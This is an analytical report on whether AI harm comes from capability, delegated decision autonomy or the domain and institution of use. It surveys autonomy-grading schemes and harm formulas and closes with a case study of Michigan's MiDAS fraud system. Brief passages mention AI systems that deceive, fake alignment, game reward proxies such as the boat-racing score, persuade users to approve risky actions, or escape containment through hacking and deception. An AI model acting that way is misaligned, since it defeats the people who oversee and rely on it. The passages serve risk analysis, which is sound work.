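# Decision autonomy and capability as sources of AI risk across application domains

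## Capability, autonomy and the stakes of a decision

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to judge benefit claims, place trades, steer cars, read medical scans and write software. When such a system does harm, the cause may lie in how capable it was, how much people let it decide without checking, or the field where they used it. These factors vary independently. A government agency might run a simple program that compares two databases and sends a penalty notice wherever the figures differ, with no official reading the notices first. The program has hardly any ability, yet it can take money from thousands of people who owe nothing. A hospital, by contrast, might give its doctors a language model (a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply) that beats most specialists in written examinations but only answers questions. The model is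 far more capable than the penalty program, but its mistakes have no effect until a doctor acts on them, and a doctor who notices one can ignore it.

The two examples do not show which property matters more. The penalty program would do less damage if officials checked its notices or if it compared the figures correctly. The language model could do a great deal of damage if someone used it for help with a weapon. Writers on AI also use the same few words for different things, so the definitions need care.

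### Terms

Capability is what a system can do when allowed to try, as measured by tests. Developers and regulators sometimes set a capability threshold, a tested level of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Decision autonomy is the extent to which a system's choices take effect without a person approving them. Authority covers the actions a system has the permission and equipment to take, regardless of its skill. For example, a program that holds the password to a payments account has authority over the money even if it is bad at arithmetic.

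Delegation means that a person or organisation hands a decision to a machine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes it as passing on authority and assigning responsibility as well as dividing up a job, so somebody has to answer for the outcome.

Authority and autonomy are different properties of an AI agent, which is an AI system with tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference with two imagined agents. The first can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. The second has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. The first agent has more autonomy, even though it can do much less.

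Some researchers use these words differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the field has no standard definition of an agent, and they describe autonomy as a capacity to operate without outside guidance. By their definition, a system can have autonomy that nobody lets it exercise. The same system would have little autonomy under Feng and colleagues' definition, which depends on how far a designer leaves the user out.

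With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. This supervision can be weaker than it sounds. In the scoring scheme of *Recursive Governance* (2026), the on-the-loop level lets an action go ahead after a timeout, so an absent supervisor in effect approves every action. Requiring a person's approval can also achieve little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of agents that ask for permission.

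### How researchers grade autonomy

A system described as "automated" may do only part of a job and leave the rest to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore grades four functions separately, from fully manual to fully automatic: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A radar display that collects and sorts signals by itself but leaves the response to an operator scores high on the first two functions and low on the last two. The penalty program is automatic in all four. The paper recommends that designers choose the levels mainly by their effect on human performance, since automation changes the work that people do and can add new demands for coordination. Reliability and the severity of a bad outcome are secondary criteria.

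Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user, and they illustrate each role with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. An operator plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, splits the work with it and can take over at any moment. A consultant gives feedback and direction, but the agent does the planning and the work. The agent contacts an approver only when it hits an obstacle, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

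The model, the tools and the computer stay the same across all five versions, which is the basis for the paper's main claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. The claim seems right about what designers can do. They can build a system that is able to act but has to ask first, and they can also let a poor system run on its own.

Capability and autonomy are harder to separate when autonomy is measured. Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level by running it on a task with no help, then adding user involvement step by step until it reaches a set success rate. A more capable agent would need less help and so be rated more autonomous, even if its developer meant it to consult the user constantly. The test measures how much autonomy an agent could sustain, which is closer to its capability than to the autonomy it was designed to have.

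Several proposals from 2026 keep two sets of scores. The most concrete comes from ExxonMobil, where Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rate what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what it may do from A1 to A5. The capability rating sets a ceiling on the permission, and reviewers then decide how far below the ceiling to stay. They describe two systems in use:

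- A system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data rates C4 but runs at A3, where a person approves consequential actions. Staff can check its output against the true data and reverse a repair, though a bad repair job could corrupt other systems downstream.
- A system that helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year rates C3 but runs at A2, advice only. Nobody can verify its conclusions independently, and a wrongly sized piece of equipment cannot be undone once it is down the well.

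Zheng and colleagues give no figures on errors or losses, so the examples show that a company can work with two scales, but not whether doing so prevents harm. On a strict reading, though, their ceiling would have prevented the penalty program from ever running on its own.

Other schemes separate more factors. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has twelve dimensions and rates autonomy (how closely people supervise) separately from action authority (from read-only access to full power over transactions). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences typical of the domain, and usage and safety record. It places a system in the highest tier that any one axis indicates. Toh and Jain also hold that autonomy multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction. If so, their rule can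 underrate a system that is moderate on every axis, which could be more dangerous than one that is extreme on one axis and negligible on the others.

### What differs between domains

An application domain is a field of use with its own stakes, speed, reversibility and institutions. The same software can be harmless in one domain and dangerous in another, so *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) locates risk in the use of a system for a particular decision, not in the system itself. The size of the risk depends partly on how much weight people give the system's output relative to other evidence.

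Decisions differ most plainly in how much is lost when they go wrong, and almost as plainly in whether they can be reversed. Tomašev and colleagues contrast a drafted email, which the writer can delete, with a sent email, an executed trade or a deleted database. Ease of checking also matters. They say it varies enormously, since a computer can verify a mathematical proof, while open-ended research needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) names the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions, alongside its autonomy, in its framework for agentic AI. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) adds the domain's tolerance for error to the factors that companies entering Singapore should weigh.

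The speed of a decision determines whether anyone can step in. A reviewer with a week to read a file can catch mistakes that a supervisor with two seconds cannot. The number of people affected matters because an agency that applies one faulty rule to everybody repeats the same mistake in every case. In some domains, adversaries search for inputs that a system gets wrong, so tests under ordinary conditions will understate how often it fails.

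### A simple model of expected harm

A short formula shows how these pieces fit together. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

expected harm = N × p × (1 − r) × L

The total loss from wrong decisions depends on how many decisions are acted on, the chance of an error in each, the share of errors that people catch in time, and the loss from each error they miss. Capability mostly affects the chance of an error. Decision autonomy mostly affects the share of errors caught, since removing review removes the chance to catch them, and wider delegation increases the number of decisions acted on. The domain determines the loss from each missed error and largely determines what share of errors people can catch.

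If a system makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 2%, it makes 200 errors. If reviewers catch half of them, 100 get past review, and at a loss (L) of 1,000 per missed error, the expected harm is 100,000. The table keeps L at 1,000 and varies the other inputs.

| Arrangement | N | p | r | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system, reviewed | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| Weaker system, no review | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0 | 200,000 |
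| Better system, no review | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Better system, no review, ten times the decisions | 100,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Better system, reviewed | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 25,000 |

The better system does half the harm of the weaker one, even though nobody reviews its decisions. But if the organisation trusts it with ten times as many decisions because of its record, total harm rises to five times that of the weaker system. Whether this is worse overall depends on who would otherwise have made the other 90,000 decisions, and how well.

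Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive a similar formula, which multiplies the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the harm. In their hypothetical example, a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month with a 3% failure rate and a loss of $50,000 per harmful failure. The expected loss is $1,275,000 a month if 85% of failures go through unchecked, and $225,000 if reviewers catch 85% of them.

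When factors multiply, the share of the harm attributed to each depends on the order in which they change. Harm rises by 175,000 between the best row of the table, at 25,000, and the weaker system running unreviewed, at 200,000. Removing review first raises harm by 25,000 and the drop in quality adds the other 150,000, so autonomy accounts for 14% of the increase. If the switch to the weaker system comes first, removing review then adds 100,000, or 57%. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either order. Taking logarithms would give review a one-third share in either order, but only for this pair of systems. The same problem arises when Srivastava and Sah apply assumed inputs to a real trading failure. Tighter oversight alone cuts the loss by 83% and better testing alone by 90%, which cannot both be shares of one total because they add up to more than 100%.

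Anyone who calls autonomy or capability the main source of a harm has to specify a comparison, such as the same system with real human review or a better system with the same authority. Either change alone may prevent most of the damage.

The factors also affect one another, which the formula does not show. Srivastava and Sah assume that the level of automation does not affect the failure rate, but they concede that heavy automation may discourage testing. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a more capable system also faces different decisions, because it has options that people lack and can create situations that they would never face. Improving p can therefore change N and L. Feng and colleagues note that review may also introduce errors that the agent would have avoided, when users cannot follow very complex material.

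Errors can also spread from one action to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which the cost per action is c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa), where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review, h the basic harm from an unreviewed action and β the rate at which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors do not spread, reviewing either everything or nothing minimizes the cost. If they do, each additional unreviewed action adds more harm than the one before. In the worked example, where errors spread and h is a third of c, the optimum leaves 78% of actions unreviewed.

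The formula does not cover some harms. Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. It may involve no error, because the system does exactly what the user asked, so p is zero and so is the formula's result. The relevant measure for misuse is uplift, the added success that a person gains at a task from AI help compared with other resources. The formula would also fail for a system that pursued its own goals, because its harmful choices would not be random errors. Feng and colleagues suggest that such an agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions, in which case r would be lowest where it mattered most.

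Averages also hide rare disasters that affect many decisions at once. With independent errors, the unreviewed weaker system makes about 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and rarely many more or fewer. If instead a single shared fault has a 2% chance of spoiling all 10,000, the expected harm is still 200,000, but there is a 98% chance of no loss and a 2% chance of losing ten million.

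## Three accounts of where the harm comes from

Researchers often name a main source of harm without saying what they are comparing it with. Their arguments amount to three accounts. In the delegation account, harm comes from letting machines decide. In the capability account, it comes from what machines can do. In the institutional account, it comes from the field of use and from organisations that deploy systems there without checking them.

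Any of these accounts could be right about everyday harm and wrong about catastrophe. Wrongful penalties, leaked data and car crashes can ruin people's lives, but society survives them and can learn from them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out what else a claim about catastrophe has to show. It distinguishes between human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Anyone who argues that a disaster would lead to one of these outcomes has to explain, with evidence for each step, how the first failure spreads, why nobody stops it and why the survivors cannot rebuild.

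### Delegation

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make the plainest case against delegation. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they grade systems by how much of a program's course the model controls:

- A simple processor produces text, and code that people wrote does everything else.
- A router picks which of several prepared paths the program takes.
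- A tool-calling system picks a function and the inputs to give it.
- A multi-step agent decides what to do next and when to stop.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" sorts statements about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news reports under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. It then assesses what happens to each value as control passes from people to the model. It concludes that the risk to people rises as users cede more control, and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

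The argument for drawing the line at the last level is security. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes its own code can open a breach no developer foresaw. Risk also grows across the lower levels, because an early mistake in a long chain of steps corrupts the later ones. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is usually right. In the formula for expected harm, a lower error rate (p) may therefore bring a lower share of errors caught (r).

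This work carefully sorts what people have written about agents, but it does not measure harm at any level of autonomy. The ratings are judgements, and the main text and appendix disagree on two of them. In the main text, autonomy may either help or add risk for equity, but only adds risk for humanlikeness. The appendix reverses these ratings. By the main text's ratings, autonomy only adds risk for nine of the 14 values and may also help with the other five (assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability). Seven values carry a risk that comes from the underlying model and is present at every level. A language model that invents facts will do so even as a simple processor, and greater autonomy lets those invented facts spread further. This supports the view that autonomy multiplies a model's faults, which is a weaker claim than that autonomy is the source of the harm.

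The scale also leaves out some delegation. People wrote every rule in the penalty program in the earlier example, so it would sit at the bottom, where a human is supposedly in control, even though no official reads the notices. A multi-step agent that must ask permission before every purchase would sit three levels higher. Mitchell and colleagues designed the scale for systems with machine-learned models, and it is probably not very informative about simple programs that make official decisions.

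A second position paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025), reaches nearly the same conclusion but defines "fully autonomous" differently, reserving the term for a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Much of its evidence concerns models that deceive, cheat on their training objectives or pretend to share their trainers' goals. These are faults in how a model behaves, and the model's authority determines only how much damage they can do. Adewumi and colleagues also consider autonomous weapons an existential threat at the middle level of their three-level scale, where a system adapts to its surroundings but does not set its own goals, so they think the danger begins before full autonomy.

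Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, offer a better description of what people hand over. They name four properties that make a system more agentic:

- Underspecification is how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world with no person in between, which is close to decision autonomy.
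- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if built to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predicts over a long period.

On this account, a factory robot that runs for months without an operator is autonomous but not agentic, because it affects only the product it is supposed to make. A system that takes a topic and returns a finished literature review is more agentic than a search engine, because the user no longer chooses which papers matter.

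These properties allow harm without any malfunction. Chan and colleagues cite a system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which left the course and drove in circles, collecting points without ever finishing the race. They also cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. No single rent would have looked important to a reviewer. Such cases strengthen the delegation account because it no longer depends on errors. They also weaken the usual remedy of human approval, since a person who approves decisions one at a time may approve every step towards a bad result.

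People make mistakes too, so delegating a decision to a machine reduces harm if the machine decides better than the official or driver it replaces. The best reply to this objection is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), because its argument works even if each act of delegation is reasonable. The paper argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

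If machines replace workers, households no longer receive most of the money, and what they want matters less to the economy. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep representing its citizens. Companies can spend their new wealth on changing laws and public opinion, which speeds up the replacement of workers. In the milder version, people stay prosperous but lose influence over where resources go. In the severe version, they can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and no company acts foolishly, since a company that kept strict human oversight would lose business to rivals that did not.

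Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, goes further by imagining an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over the decisions of someone who cannot make them well. People would gradually lose their skill at making decisions, and overruling the machine would only make outcomes worse. His argument assumes that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. Someone willing to trade some control over their life for better health would see a loss in this scenario, but perhaps not a catastrophe.

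Both arguments depend on machines becoming very capable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while people were still better or cheaper at most work, companies and governments would have much less reason to hand the work over. In gradual disempowerment, therefore, the harm comes from delegation, which growing capability drives, and stopping either the delegation or the growth would stop the harm.

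In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building capable AI without delegating decisions to it. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but unable to act on the world. They argue that an AI needs all three components to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most disasters of that type.

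The proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and would only estimate how likely an answer is to be true. One part would generate explanations of the data, and another would average over them. If two explanations fit the evidence equally well and only one implies that a planned action is dangerous, the system should report a substantial chance of harm. It could also block other AI agents' actions when the chance of harm is too high. In 2025 the design was a research plan, and its methods had worked only on narrow problems, with models far smaller than the leading ones.

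If losing control requires intelligence, goals and the means to act, it doesn't follow that any one of them is the source of the danger. Bengio and colleagues remove the goals and most of the means to act, but keep the intelligence because it makes the system useful. That is a good engineering reason, but it doesn't show that intelligence contributes less to the danger. They also consider limiting intelligence instead, as with an agent that knows only how to drive a car.

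### Capability

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use a Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or to write propaganda for swinging an election. Taking authority away from the system would not help in these cases, because the user makes the harmful decision and carries it out. Limiting the abilities that users can access could help, for instance by having the system withhold answers above a certain risk. Company capability thresholds rest on similar reasoning.

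Misuse is the clearest argument for the capability account. Another is that acting alone for a long time is itself a capability. An agent that loses track of its task after ten minutes can do little with permission to work unsupervised for a week. Developers may also add this capability unintentionally while trying to build a better model, which Chan and colleagues call emergent agency. Models trained only to predict the next word turned out to be usable for multi-step tasks with software tools, and telling them to think step by step greatly improved their sequential reasoning.

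The same goal can also become more dangerous as a system gets better at pursuing it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with an apocryphal nail factory. Given a quota for the number of nails, the factory made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When the quota was set by weight, it made a few enormous ones that were also useless. The number of nails is a fair proxy for useful output as long as nobody tries too hard to maximise it, but a strong optimiser finds ways to raise the number without making more useful nails. Chan and colleagues likewise report that larger models or longer training can abruptly increase how much systems exploit proxies in this way.

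Weak systems cannot do much damage on purpose. To escape human control, a system would need skills such as hacking and deception, and Bengio and colleagues argue that greater ability raises both the chance of success and the damage that follows. This argument applies to catastrophes that a system causes deliberately, but doesn't cover harm caused by mistakes, such as the penalty program's.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, poses the hardest challenge to remedies based on delegation. It responds to the suggestion that developers should build only tools, which give people information and leave the decisions to them. Branwen argues that a tool works no faster than the person who reads its output and acts on it, so where speed is an advantage, a competitor who removes that person will win.

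Gwern also argues that agents are better learners. A system that can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time should improve faster than one that only receives what its designers provide. The skill of choosing good actions also applies to a system's own thinking. If he is right, people who use only tools give up intelligence as well as speed, and they may eventually switch to agents.

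Much of the support for this comes from writers who worry about delegation. Chan and colleagues expect agentic systems to be cheaper, because they need less human attention, and sometimes better, because they can find solutions that no person would have specified. They give the example of AlphaGo's baffling 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They also expect each military to fear being slower than its rivals. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could turn even a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result.

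Competition does not fully determine how much people delegate, however. Chan and colleagues insist that ceding decisions to machines would result from human choices and is not inevitable. ExxonMobil, in the earlier example, gives its systems less permission than their ability would allow. Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2025 that technology companies had held back agents that could make purchases by themselves, which shows that restraint is possible, though not that it lasts. If capability does harm only by tempting people to delegate, a rule against delegating would prevent the harm even as systems improve.

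Proponents of the capability account reply that such a rule would have to bind everyone and would not prevent misuse. How much universal compliance matters depends on the harm. If nine in ten benefit agencies keep real human review, they prevent roughly nine tenths of the wrongful penalties, assuming the agencies are alike. But one AI developer that builds an agent able to escape control may cause a disaster even if the other nine refuse to build one. The capability account is therefore more convincing on catastrophe than on everyday harm.

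There is a more careful version that compares capability with the means of controlling it. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap at time t as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap can widen without danger if there is margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, as they admit, so nobody can calculate G. Still, the expression corrects the assumption that a more capable system is always a more dangerous one. It also makes half of the problem a matter of institutions.

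### Institutions and domains

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that AI systems in use often do not work. It argues that developers build them haphazardly and promote them deceptively, and that organisations deploy them indiscriminately. The paper uses case studies to classify how systems fail. It also criticises scholars, journalists and policymakers for debating whether a system is ethical or shares human values before anyone has asked whether it does its job.

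Chan and colleagues take examples from this work, including missing safety features and tasks that no system could perform, such as inferring from people's appearance whether they are criminals. For the impossible tasks, neither better technology nor human review would prevent the harm. A more capable model cannot read criminality from a face if faces do not reveal it, and a reviewer with nothing to check the output against may simply defer to it. The harm stops only if an organisation declines to use the system.

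These failures also show that the capability account is ambiguous. In misuse and loss of control, harm comes from systems that are too capable, whereas in the failures that Raji and colleagues describe, it comes from systems that are not capable enough. A more capable model would make the first problem worse and the second one better. Anyone who uses the account to explain a case has to say whether too much or too little capability caused the harm, or the account will fit every outcome.

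Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, extend the institutional account to future systems in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its large effects on society to unfold over decades. New methods may arrive quickly, but turning them into products takes longer, and organisations, laws and habits take longer still to adapt. They also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. They argue that society can limit the power of AI systems even as capability grows, through audits, monitoring, fail-safes and the old security principle that a program gets only the access it needs.

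They treat misuse in the same way. Whether an email is fraud or ordinary marketing depends on who sends it and why, and the model that writes it may not have that information. They therefore put more trust in defences outside the model, such as mail filters. They see careless races to deploy systems as a problem of particular industries, which those industries' regulators can address. This directly answers Gwern, because the most autonomous product does not win if the law or customers punish its failures.

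*AI as Normal Technology* and *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* both trace harm to institutions, but their accounts are hard to reconcile. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be slow and cautious where the stakes are high, whereas Raji and colleagues describe organisations adopting systems that do not work at all. Chan and colleagues side with Raji and colleagues. They accept that past failures should discourage deployment, but they think this does little to counter hype and heavy investment, and they point to repeated cycles of deployment and failure.

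Each description may be true of different fields. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a safety regulator before it sells anything, while an agency buying software to screen claimants may face no comparable test. The people harmed may also have little power to complain. If so, caution depends less on how much harm is possible than on whether anyone can hold the deploying organisation accountable for its mistakes.

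The institutional account is too easy to apply. After any accident, an investigator can find a manager who ignored a warning or a test that nobody ran, so the account doesn't explain why a particular accident happened. Like the other accounts, it needs a comparison, such as between two organisations that give the same system the same authority, where only one tests it properly and lets staff stop it. It also helps to separate the effects of the domain from those of the institution. An agency can change its appeal procedure, but a hospital cannot reverse a patient's death, whatever procedures it adopts.

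Its claim about catastrophe is less secure. Institutions mostly learn by failing, then investigating and changing the rules, and this works only if they survive the failure. Bengio and colleagues argue that severe risks of unknown probability call for precautions in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities well enough to base policy on them. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whatever its cause, and they warn that confining AI to a few trusted developers would create single points of failure. The two sides disagree largely about whether the first serious loss of control would be small enough to learn from. Neither can settle that by citing past technologies, because they disagree about whether AI will resemble them.

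Some evidence fits more than one account. Mitchell and colleagues cite nuclear false alarms as a reason to keep people in control, but the people involved could recognise the alarms as false because they had separate warning systems to compare. Human judgement, good equipment and sound procedure all contributed, and these incidents do not show which of them were necessary.

### What the cases should show

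Organisations tend to give more authority to more capable systems, so the effects of capability and authority are hard to tell apart. Cases where only one is high are more informative, such as simple programs with wide authority or capable systems with none. In these cases, the three accounts lead to different predictions about how changing the system's capability or authority would have affected the outcome.

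| Change or comparison | If delegation is the main source | If capability is the main source | If domain and institution are the main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add real human review | Most of the harm disappears | Misuse continues, and reviewers miss errors they cannot understand | It works only if reviewers have time, information and the power to refuse |
| Give a better system the same authority | Harm persists, and may grow as people check less | Accidents fall, but deliberate harm becomes more serious | Little changes if nobody tests the system or the task is impossible |
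| Move the same system and authority elsewhere | Similar harm | Similar harm | Very different harm |
| Let a capable system only give advice | Little harm | Serious harm if users intend it | Harm depends on who has access and what protects others |

Each row can provide evidence against an account. If a weak program ruins lives even though competent staff review every decision properly, delegation cannot be the main explanation. Delegation also looks less important than decision quality if a much better system with the same unchecked authority would have done almost no damage. Serious harm from a system that only answers questions would count against the delegation account too, but it would support the capability account only if the answers actually made the user more able to cause harm. The institutional account would be weaker if careful and careless organisations had similar losses with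 the same technology.

If Gwern is right, people should approve fewer actions individually and turn more of their tools into agents as systems improve, even where they began with firm rules against it. Researchers can test this with usage data but not with single accidents. The slow harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe is harder to test for, because it can happen without any particular decision going wrong, which would leave no incident to record.

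None of the cases is an existential catastrophe, so they can only partly test the claims about catastrophe. For example, an agent breaking out of a test environment would be evidence that containment can fail, but not that people could never regain control.

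## Benefit fraud decisions in Michigan and Australia

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could accuse a claimant of fraud, set a penalty and start collecting the money without an official reviewing the case. In Australia, an automated scheme that critics called Robodebt billed hundreds of thousands of people for welfare debts that the government had no lawful basis to claim.

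Both systems had little capability and a lot of authority, so the delegation account should fit them well. Michigan also offers unusual evidence, because the state later rechecked tens of thousands of fraud findings and reported separately on those that MiDAS made alone and those that staff helped make.

### How MiDAS found fraud

In a 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed logic trees (fixed sequences of if-then rules) that the agency had supplied.

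MiDAS began by comparing the wages that employers reported with the income that claimants had declared. Employers often gave one figure for a whole quarter, while claimants reported weekly. The claimants alleged, as the same court summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), that MiDAS divided the quarter's wages evenly among the weeks, even if a claimant had truthfully reported weeks without pay. The agency called this income spreading. One of the five, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency claimed back $362 for each of those weeks.

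A mismatch triggered a multiple-choice questionnaire, which claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. The form did not explain what had raised the suspicion or warn that the agency would treat a failure to respond as fraud. Many people say they never saw it. MiDAS searched old claims, so some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and some letters went to old addresses.

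If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Certain answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. A finding of fraud meant that the person had lied on purpose, but the program could not determine that from its only evidence, which was two figures that differed and a form that was missing or had one of those answers ticked.

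MiDAS usually made these findings at night and then sent the notices. Two of the notices had the same title and form number but different contents. The notices demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, depending on the amount overpaid. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose former employer said she had quit voluntarily, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and arranged for the tax authorities to hand over the person's refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

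Claimants could appeal to a judge, but only if they found out about the case in time. When Michigan's Auditor General examined MiDAS in 2016, judges were upholding only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, as FOX 17 reported in *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). They upheld 21% of the agency's decisions in other disputes. The appeals backlog had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

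### Automated and staff-assisted findings

The best-known figure for MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from a partial review in 2016, which Michigan Public covered in *State review* (2016). The state had rechecked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017), and 20,965 turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades in *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The 2018 court opinion repeats the 93% and the 22,427 as the claimants' allegation and attributes them to the Auditor General, although the agency itself appears to have done the review.

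The agency published its final results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. It had reviewed 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. The table shows these results alongside the 2016 figures and an interim count from *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

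| Findings | Review | Cases checked | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Partial, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Fully automated | Final, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff-assisted | Interim, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Staff-assisted | Final, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

Comparing 93% with 44% therefore mixes an early partial count with a final one. The proper comparison is 85% with 44%. If the final count includes all the cases from 2016, the agency reversed about 74% of the automated findings it checked later, a lower rate than in the early batch. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that more than 34,000 people were wrongly accused. That number is 85% of the 40,195 automated findings, so it probably counts cases rather than people and leaves out roughly 9,900 reversals in which staff had been involved.

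Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may still have owed some repayment. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The accusation and the penalty were wrong. Because the penalty could be up to four times the overpayment, it was often much larger than any repayment due.

Few other records allow a comparison like this, because the two sets of findings came from the same agency and software in the same two years, and the agency later rechecked both. Comparing an automated office with a traditional one usually means allowing for different laws, claimants and standards of review.

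Still, the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff-assisted cases as ones that a computer flagged but that later involved staff and contact with the claimant. The fully automated cases probably included a larger share of people who never answered a questionnaire and whose silence was the only evidence of fraud. Some of the gap may therefore reflect weaker cases rather than the absence of staff. Only an experiment that sent similar cases down both routes could separate these two causes.

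There is also a bias in the other direction, because the review covered only cases that ended in a penalty. Its figures leave out any weak case that an investigator dropped. The 44% is therefore the error rate among accusations that got past staff, and does not measure how many false accusations staff stopped.

It is unclear how much staff did. An employee opened both of Cole's cases, but according to the log, MiDAS moved each from pending to closed within seconds. An agency witness believed that an examiner had made the findings in the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but according to the log, MiDAS made them, at times between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

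The agency reversed about 44,100 findings in all. Even if staff involvement explains the whole gap, a 44% rate across all cases would still have produced about 27,600 false findings, more than three fifths of that total.

The interim review helps explain why the staff-assisted findings were so poor. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often did not, so some of these claimants may have been working while they collected benefits. Without the averaging cases, the reversal rate for staff-assisted findings falls from 47.5% to about 20%. Another 15% of reversals came from new information the agency got by contacting the claimant, and 7.5% from information that reached the file after the decision.

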